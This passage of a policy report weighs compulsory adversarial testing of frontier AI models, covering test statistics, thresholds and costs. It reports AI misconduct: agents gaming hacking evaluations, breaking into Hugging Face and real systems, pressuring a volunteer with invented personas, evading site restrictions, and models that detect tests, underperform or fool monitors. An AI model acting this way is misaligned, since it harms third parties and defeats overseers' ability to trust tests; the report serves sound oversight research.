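| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
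| Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation, with help from the government | Low | Low | Low |

The first option includes penetration tests run by the government. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers warn against treating the older regimes as best practice, because some features were political compromises. They recommend the strict option only if policymakers believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. That belief is harder to test than its nuclear equivalent, because there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing great harm to society.

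### What carries over to AI

The banking tests would transfer most easily to an AI developer's own computer network. A thief who wants to copy a model's weights has to steal passwords and move between machines, just as someone hacking a bank would. Testers with CBEST experience could start testing the network almost immediately, and the developer would know how to fix much of what they found.

The approach used in these sectors is harder to apply to testing the model, but several features would still be useful. Under DORA the regulator decides who is tested, so a manager cannot avoid a test by declaring the risk low. Officials approve the testers and the plan but do not have to devise the attacks. The repair plan names a person responsible for each fault, and an AI developer could produce the same document for a jailbreak. The nuclear exercises show the risk of letting the people being tested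 control the conditions, for example by adding guards for the day. An AI developer could similarly give testers a version of the model with stronger filters than its customers would get.

Known good practice carries over to AI much less well. When CBEST attackers find a password in a spreadsheet, everybody agrees on what the bank should do. If testers find that Larch, the imaginary model, looks for ways around passwords, its developer has no standard way to fix it. Retraining might remove the behaviour or only make it rarer in the situations that the testers tried. If a law copied DORA's requirement for a repair plan, the developer could still be unsure what to write in it.

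Threats to banks are also fairly stable. Attackers change their tools, but the reviews of 2023 to 2025 show them exploiting much the same mistakes, so a test every three years can still be useful. The NRC can likewise describe the attackers a plant must defeat and keep that description for years. An AI developer, however, may train a model with new abilities a few months after the last test, and the danger can come from the model itself as well as from an outsider.

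DORA's timetable would therefore be far too slow. A firm has six months, or about 26 weeks, to define the scope of its test. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks and the attack at least 12. The replay can take up to ten weeks after that, and the firm then has eight weeks from the authority's acceptance of the test reports to submit its repair plan. Even if officials approved every document on the day they received it, a firm that used all its time would need about

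26 + 4 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 60 weeks

By then an AI developer would probably have replaced the model. The attack takes only a fifth of that time, so an AI regulator could avoid most of the delay by approving testers in advance and agreeing the main scenarios before the developer finishes training. But even 12 weeks is three times the 20 business days that Europe's Code of Practice suggests for most AI evaluations, and a bank can stay open while its testers work.

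## Whether adversarial testing of AI is reliable enough to require

If a tester gets an AI model to explain correctly how to make a nerve agent, officials know the model can give such help, just as a nuclear regulator knows a plant's defences can fail when mock attackers reach its equipment. If the tester fails, the model may be safe, or the tester may have lacked time, skill or luck. A duty to test would therefore give officials good evidence about the weaknesses testers find, but much poorer evidence that no others exist.

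### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers give the imaginary Larch n separate jobs that each involve a forbidden folder, and it never opens one. If p is the true rate at which Larch opens the folder, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives approximately

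p = 3 ÷ n

so after 3,000 clean jobs the limit is 0.1%. Larch may never open a folder, but the test can't rule out that it does so once in a thousand jobs. At that rate, 10 million such jobs would produce 10,000 break-ins.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a faulty model would get through a test without failing once.

| True failure rate | 520 tries | 2,100 tries | 10,000 tries |
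|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would usually pass all of them.

How many tries an official should require depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose the official thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe one fails half as often, 915 tries without a failure would justify release. If an unsafe model fails 0.01% of the time and a safe one again fails half as often, the number rises to 92,097.

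Kaur uses the same mathematics to defend clean results where failures are common. If 520 tries produce no failures, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. Even a single failure favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. So a tester's success proves that a model can fail, but not that it fails often. Officials mainly need to know how often a model produces insults or bad medical advice, but with nerve agents even one failure may be too many.

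### Why attackers do better than the average

The limit of 3 ÷ n assumes that the tries are independent. Testers often write one prompt and reword it many times, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. The upper limit rises to roughly 0.34%, or 34,000 failures in 10 million requests.

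A company could also repeat the test until it liked the answer. A model that fails once in a thousand tries has a 5% chance of a clean run of 3,000. Over 20 fresh runs, the chance of at least one clean run is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

and a company that published only that run would seem to have met its limit. Kaur wants developers to register their test plans and decision criteria in advance, which would make this harder to hide.

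Even the corrected limit is too optimistic for real attackers, because it describes the average result over the testers' prompts, and an attacker has no reason to choose prompts at random. Someone with a 0.1% chance of success on each try would have a 63% chance of getting through within 1,000 independent tries. A competent attacker would do better by adjusting prompts that nearly worked. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it or post it online, and the failure rate for that request may jump from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

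Human red teams adapt too, which makes their results more valuable but harder to count. Kaur counts an expert's hundred attempts, each based on the last, as one trial, because one bad idea at the start can spoil them all. That one trial can still be strong evidence. If a team would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, then failing to break a model cuts the odds that it is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. It would take about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, failing to break one reduces the odds by only a third.

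Officials would therefore need to know how good the testers are at finding faults. One way to find out is to give them a model with a known fault. Larch's developer could train a copy of Larch to open forbidden folders, give it to the testers without warning and see how often they noticed. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their tests catch them.

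### Comparing attack success rates

Supporters of fixed tests want to compare developers, which is harder than judging one model. By Kaur's figures, testers would need about 3,700 independent prompts per model to have a good chance of detecting a difference between one that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time.

More prompts don't help if two tests measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* makes this point with a drug trial. Nobody would call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Red-teaming studies make similar comparisons when one counts single attempts and another counts the best of many. If each attempt works 2% of the time, a study that allows 50 independent attempts per request will report

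1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

for the same model.

The rate also depends on who judges the answers. The paper gives the example of a test that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful, which would be perfectly precise but worthless. Real judges, often AI models themselves, make subtler mistakes. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, cite an experiment in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every monitor that judged models by their output. Testers can also overstate a danger, because an answer that looks dangerous may be useless to a criminal.

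Other critics think red teaming itself is too vaguely defined. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined red-teaming exercises and warned that treating them as a cure for every AI risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but protect nobody. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues still saw no agreement on the scope of red teaming, its structure or how to judge it. They add that most testing is in English and that most AI experts overlook threats from insiders. In their view, testing is only for show unless the company tracks the faults its testers find, fixes them and checks the fixes.

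Those criticisms matter for what a law should require. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that published safety claims usually lack the details an outsider would need to repeat the test. Kaur looked at nine safety documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tries. Developers could report both figures for the tests they run now.

### Models that recognise a test

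If a model can tell when someone is testing it, more tries won't make the test reliable. If Larch behaves well whenever a job looks artificial, 3,000 artificial jobs won't show how it behaves on real ones. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and "alter their behaviour accordingly".

The evidence that models deliberately hide abilities is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models that reasoned openly about underperforming. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the search found none, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. AISI also showed that models can underperform when told to, sometimes too subtly for its detectors to catch.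 The search might have missed a model that hid its abilities without writing down its reasons.

Models can also mistake a real setting for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the exercises to the internet. When Anthropic edited one record to make the real setting clearer, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. So a model's belief that it is in a test may explain some bad behaviour, but developers cannot use that belief to dismiss all of it.

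### Evidence that testing helps

The best evidence in favour of testing comes from AISI's attempts to get past safeguards against biological misuse. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests. On the second, finding one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and the expert had to invent a new attack.

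AISI has found such a jailbreak in every system it has tested. A report that only listed which systems its experts had broken would not distinguish between these two. The time an expert needs to break a system is more informative, much as a safe is rated by how many minutes it should resist a burglar's tools. This measure also avoids some of the problems with clean results, because it doesn't depend on the testers failing.

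The improvement has been uneven. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and protection was often much weaker outside biology. More capable models were hardly any more resistant to attacks, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. This gives some support to making testing compulsory, since a careless developer could do much better with methods that others already use.

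AISI's comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from testing. Over the same period, companies added new kinds of training and live monitoring and got faster at finding and repairing jailbreaks. Individual repairs are easier to trace to testing. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same year that it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many requests.

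A developer can make fixes of this kind only while it controls the model. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot repair those copies. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for models with downloadable weights. AISI also finds that people can cheaply remove these models' trained refusals, so a test has to measure what the model can do without them.

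### When the test does the damage

In 2026 several tests of models with reduced safeguards harmed or threatened people who had nothing to do with them.

The July break-in at Hugging Face began with OpenAI's hacking evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. An OpenAI team had seen signs of the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in late May,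 but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant those signs were.

AISI, a government tester, had an accident in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, and in 10 runs the agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several of the actions nearly succeeded.

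No model had escaped from AISI's test environment. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, both common practice. Some of the tasks also contained errors that made them look impossible to solve within the rules. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the exercise live, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring. It then stopped every run within an hour. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes.

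Milder accidents happened outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and working around restrictions to reach data. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

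Developers ran these tests without a legal duty to, so leaving testing to their discretion would not have prevented the accidents. But a duty could make accidents more common if it led more organisations to run powerful models without safeguards. The Massachusetts proposal would require evaluations at least every 120 days, and some of the evaluators would be new to the work. Even AISI, which is among the most experienced testers in the world, failed to foresee what happened.

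A law that requires dangerous tests should therefore require testers to contain them. AISI's changes would be a reasonable starting point. It now requires a reason for allowing internet access, is introducing live monitoring that can block an action, and is adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar monitor, which blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Legislators could write these rules in some detail, because testers already agree on much of what containment should involve.

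Containment can make a test less reliable. A test without internet access may understate what a model could do for a criminal who has that access, and an artificial network may be easier for the model to recognise as a test. Testers can reduce the problem by allowing access to a few approved sites or by building better copies of real ones, but they probably cannot remove it.

Legislators would also have to decide which models the containment rules cover. The model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Rules that took effect only shortly before a public launch would not have covered it.

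Reporting accidents takes some skill too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of its four break-ins. It didn't discover that it had missed a batch of records until it was collecting material for METR, and it then widened the search to 481 million. A company that searched less carefully could honestly report that it had nothing to disclose.

### Waiting for better tests

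Some people conclude from this that governments should wait to require testing. A compulsory test could give official approval to a result that proves little, and buyers might then trust a model more than the evidence justifies. It could also take up the time of the few people who know how to invent better tests. Waiting makes most sense before requiring a detailed protocol, because officials would have to choose among methods whose results they cannot yet compare.

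Waiting makes less sense for adversarial testing itself, because some of its weaknesses will not go away. Even three million independent tries without a failure would leave open a failure rate of one in a million, however clever the prompts were. A government that waited for a set of questions that could rule out very rare failures might wait forever. For such dangers, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Better human testers may help, but Kaur considers it an open question how much they can help with rare failures.

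Even an imperfect test can find a fault that the developer then fixes. That justifies requiring one if the fault is serious and the test is reasonably cheap and well contained. The law could leave the method open, as Europe does by asking for the "state of the art" and as some American bills do by relying on assessors who update their methods. But a developer could then choose a weak test and call the clean result reassuring.

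Reporting rules can limit that risk without prescribing how testers attack the model. A law could require developers to report the number of independent attempts, every failure, the testers' time and access, and how often the testers detected the fault in a model known to have one. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for research papers that would also work well in law: a company may not use a claim to justify a release if nobody outside the company can examine the evidence for it, even in confidence. A developer could still keep a dangerous test secret from the public but would have to show it to an assessor before relying on the result.

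Weak methods are a much better argument against a duty to pass than against a duty to test. If a clean result were enough to release a model, developers would have a reason to look for tests that find nothing. A rule that blocked any model after one successful jailbreak would have kept every system AISI reported on off the market, including the one that took seven hours to jailbreak. A workable pass mark might require that a jailbreak take experts a minimum number of hours, but nobody yet knows how many hours would be enough to stop a determined attacker.

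## Which threshold should trigger a compulsory test

An imperfect test can be worth requiring for a dangerous model, but legislators have to identify the dangerous models before anyone has tested them. They have used or proposed five kinds of trigger, and each covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

| Trigger | What it wrongly includes | What it wrongly misses | When the developer knows |
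|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU, 10<sup>26</sup> in American texts) | Large models with no dangerous ability | Small models that learned from a large one, or that reason for a long time | Before training |
| Company revenue or spending | Harmless models from rich companies | Dangerous models from small companies | When it sets its budget |
| Measured capability | Models that do well on paper but help little in practice | Abilities that the testers failed to draw out | After testing |
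| Number of users | Popular, harmless chatbots | Dangerous models with few users | After release |
| An incident or a major change | Trivial updates and honestly reported near misses | The first disaster | At the time, or too late |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, advises legislators to choose a trigger that matches the purpose of the law. User numbers suit harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. The EU's AI Act lets officials consider a model's reach, for example whether it has 10,000 registered business users. User numbers are a poor trigger when the danger is help with a biological weapon, because a single user could cause the harm.

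An incident is strong evidence of danger, but a test triggered by one comes late. If reporting a near miss leads to a compulsory test, companies have a reason to report fewer near misses. A major change is a better trigger, because a model can become more dangerous after its first test, but somebody has to define "major". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that medicines regulators have an identifiable product, the molecule. An AI developer can change a model's training, tools or instructions every week.

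### The case for compute, and what has weakened it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued for compute as the first filter. Researchers had found that a model's errors fall fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train it. Models with fewer errors can usually do more, including more harm.

Compute is also easy to calculate. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week, so reaching the European threshold takes

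10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 53,000 chip-weeks

or about 5,300 chips for ten weeks. A developer can estimate this before training starts, a data centre can confirm it, and no small company will reach it by accident. Capability tests and user counts come too late to be the first filter. Heim and Koessler wanted compute only to tell officials which models to examine. Tests would then decide which safeguards a model needed.

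Training runs were growing about fourfold a year at the time, or tenfold in about 20 months, so the American threshold should have covered much the same companies as the European one after a short delay. The difference in coverage has lasted longer than that. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10<sup>26</sup> (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided a month earlier not to release generally, was not among the three, possibly only because outsiders could not estimate its compute. The developer knows the figure and has to obey the law either way, but the public cannot easily check.

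More efficient training has weakened the link between compute and danger, because models below a fixed threshold can do more each year. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, has weakened it further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation may keep a capable model below the threshold. New York's legislators named distilled models in an early version of the RAISE Act but later removed the reference. CSIS thinks they probably realised that the rule would miss small, powerful models made in some other way.

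Developers can also make a model more capable by having it do more computation when somebody uses it, which neither the European nor the American threshold counts. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason before answering, and the model does better the longer it reasons. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The second model would be at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

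Even training compute has become harder to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much. By 2025, industry observers thought later training took 10% to 20% of the total. Suppose a model's main run used 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and later training made up 15% of the total. The total is then

9 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>

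which is above the European threshold, since the EU counts fine-tuning and synthetic data. A law that counted only the main run would miss the model.

Compute can still serve as a first filter, the limited role that Heim and Koessler gave it, because nothing else is as easy to measure so early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also concludes that this is its best use. The filter will miss some risky models. In the EU, the AI Office can catch some of these by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a scientific panel can alert it to candidates, but someone has to notice the model first.

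### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law cover companies. Their sample statute applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative.

One practical reason they give is that the list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than the models do, and legislators who are not engineers can follow it. A company trigger also avoids many of the disputes about what to count, such as whether to include a failed training run, or a small model whose design came from a large one.

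Their other main reason is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A thief might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Both models might pass separate tests that miss what they could do together.

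Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that very few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for big spenders will miss them. They find this objection harder to answer and say they have no very good solution.

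This is a serious gap in a trigger for weapons tests, because a company that spends $300 million a year could publish the weights of a model that is very good at virology without having to test it. The California report makes a similar criticism of company triggers, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. Ordinary measures such as headcount can also catch an old industrial firm that is only trying out AI. A trigger based on AI research spending mostly avoids catching such firms, but it still misses smaller companies with highly capable models.

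Michigan's H.B. 4668 combines the two approaches. It covers models that cost more than $5 million in compute if their developer spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the drafters were aiming at DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost $6 million. The FRONTIER Act also combines compute with company size, though its size limits determine only which outside checks a developer faces. A company trigger works well for deciding which developers officials should watch continuously, but less well for deciding which models need a test.

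### Biology

A capability threshold comes closest to what worries legislators, and developers already use such thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability levels that call for stronger security and tighter control over release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how one company applies them.

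Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the upper one if it can significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to develop a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

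Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos Preview passed the lower level, but it applied strong safeguards anyway. It judged that the model fell short of the upper level because its open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement were weak. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower level. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the upper level, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

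The definitions depend on the word "significantly" but don't quantify it. The best public attempt to do so is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

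Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 69% compared with 55%, and got further through most of the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

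These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline figures suggest. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The participants were also beginners at getting good answers out of a model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. By the time they published it, six months after the trial ended, developers had released stronger models.

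One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic had added biological safeguards as a precaution. The trial does not show that this was a mistake, and a clear answer would have come only after the model was no longer at the frontier. A biological threshold therefore has to be based on quicker, weaker evidence, such as written tests and expert judgement. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that written tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

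### Cyberattack

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Because of this ability, Anthropic did not release the model generally. In April 2026 it gave the model to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

No threshold in Anthropic's safety framework required this. The system card states that the decision did not stem from the framework, and hacking is not among the four catastrophic risks it assesses under that framework. A law that required tests only when a model crossed one of its developer's own thresholds could therefore have missed the ability that worried Anthropic most.

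The evidence for that ability is good but uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. UK AISI also found in its own tests that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models.

It is less clear how much better the model is at finding flaws. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by contrast, treats finding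 unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. Epoch's position seems safer, because a higher count of flaws could result from a better model or a bigger budget.

A single figure can also mislead. People often quote Anthropic's result that Mythos Preview turned Firefox bugs into working attacks 72% of the time. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that the test left out some of the browser's critical defences, and that nearly all the successes used two bugs that have since been fixed. These objections don't show that Mythos Preview is harmless, but whether it crossed a legal threshold of, say, 50% on that test would have depended as much on the browser's defences and bugs as on the model's ability.

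### Autonomy and AI research

Anthropic assesses two dangers. The first is sabotage by a model that a company relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive systems, and that is at least moderately able to pursue goals and deceive people. Anthropic thinks this danger already applies to Mythos Preview and some earlier models, but rates the overall risk as very low.

Whether a model crosses this threshold depends partly on how a company uses it. The imaginary Larch might be below the threshold while it writes small programs for customers, and above it once its developer lets Larch maintain the company's security software. A test of the model alone would not reveal the change, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating the company.

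The second danger is AI that dramatically speeds up research, which Anthropic defines as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached this level, but with less confidence than for any previous model. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI's help with research.

Of the three areas, this one has the weakest evidence. Mythos Preview already scores near the maximum on many of the objective tests, so Anthropic relies more on trends and on the impressions of its own staff, which it calls inherently subjective. Outsiders have little way to check why a company's progress sped up. A trend also can't show that two years of progress happened in one year until that year is over, which is too late for a trigger.

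### A cheap screen, then a deep test

A capability threshold cannot trigger the first test, because only a test can show whether a model has crossed it. If Larch's developer never checks whether Larch can break into networks, the developer will have no worrying result and therefore no duty to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would give developers a perverse reason not to investigate their own models.

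A law can avoid this by requiring testing in two stages. Every model above a low, crude threshold, such as a modest amount of training compute, gets a cheap compulsory screen. Models that show signs of a dangerous ability then get a thorough test by skilled attackers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, set out a similar two-stage process inside the company. Models far enough below its thresholds could keep the ordinary safeguards, while a model that moved to stronger safeguards also got a follow-up assessment.

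To see what the screen adds, suppose that 200 new models a year pass the low filter and 10 of them are dangerous. A screen costs $100,000 and a deep test $5 million. The screen flags 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of the harmless ones. Assume that a deep test is always right. Then

deep tests: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 190 = 28

total cost: 200 × $0.1 million + 28 × $5 million = $160 million

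The alternatives are to deep-test all 200 models, or only the 20 largest, which might include 7 of the dangerous ones.

| Rule | Deep tests | Cost | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep test above a high compute threshold | 20 | $100 million | 7 of 10 |
| Screen, then deep test | 28 | $160 million | 9 of 10 |
| Deep test for every model | 200 | $1 billion | 10 of 10 |

The screen finds two more dangerous models than the high threshold does, for another $60 million. Finding the tenth dangerous model costs a further $840 million, which is worthwhile only if testing it prevents more than $840 million in damage. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many harmless models the screen flags. If it flagged half of them, the law would require 104 deep tests, bringing the total cost to $540 million.

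The screen could consist of written questions on virology, a set of hacking exercises, and a few tasks that involve a forbidden folder. It would have the weaknesses of any fixed test, but they matter less here. Anthropic later explained that when it released Mythos Preview, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure how well the model could exploit flaws. A benchmark that a model has maxed out can still show that the model needs deeper testing, even though it can't measure how strong the model is. Eventually every new model will reach that mark, and officials will need a harder screen or have to test every model in depth.

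Choosing which version to screen matters more. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. A developer that screened only the early version would have underestimated how well the later one could hack. The law should therefore require another screen after substantial further training, and set a minimum effort for drawing out the model's abilities.

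The dangerous model that passes the screen will also probably have passed for a reason. It may have an ability that nobody thought to screen for, or it may behave differently in tests than in use. Officials could deep-test a random tenth of the 172 models that passed, but that would cost about $85 million and have only a 10% chance of including the one they missed. A smaller sample, repeated each year, would still give them some idea of how often the screen fails.

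### Testing before internal use

Most of the proposals for compulsory testing make release the trigger for the test. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A duty that starts at release would never apply to a model kept for internal use.

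It would also have come late for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Partners received the model six weeks later, on 7 April. The review was Anthropic's first of its kind, and no law required it. According to Ansari, Europe's AI Act does cover systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but how the duties would work in practice is still unclear.

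A better time for the screen is before a developer gives a model wide internal access or lets it act on important systems. Either step could give Larch its first chance to get at the company's own passwords. Testing much earlier is difficult because a model's abilities are still changing during training, and some staff have to use the model to test it. A developer can use planned compute to tell officials months in advance that a model above the filter is coming.

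Requiring a deep test before any internal use would delay the developer's research. If the test took the 20 business days that Europe's Code of Practice suggests, the developer would go a month without its best tool, which would give an advantage to any rival that faced no such rule. A compromise would be to require the quick screen first, then allow limited use under close monitoring during the deep test. The model would get access to security systems and its own training code only after the deep test was finished.

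A model that stays inside a company may also keep changing without a launch date. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal suits this case better than any trigger tied to a particular model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or using, and again whenever it made a decision likely to increase the danger substantially. They propose this as a duty to disclose, but a legislature could require the screen on the same schedule.

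## What compulsory testing costs and who could carry it out

Compulsory tests need skilled staff, and the developer earns nothing from a finished model while waiting for the results. For a popular model, the delay will probably cost far more than the staff.

IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee at CAISI, the federal testing body, costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. Ten such people working on one model for four weeks would cost

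10 × $350,000 × 4 ÷ 52 ≈ $270,000

and even at five times the government rate they would cost less than $1.4 million. Building the tests is more expensive. IFP's budget for a well-equipped CAISI includes $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. IFP expects a finished test to last many years before it needs a major update, which seems optimistic given how quickly models have outgrown earlier tests.

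The developer's own staff also have to help with the testing and then act on the findings. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before releasing Claude Fable 5, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams.

### What a month of waiting costs

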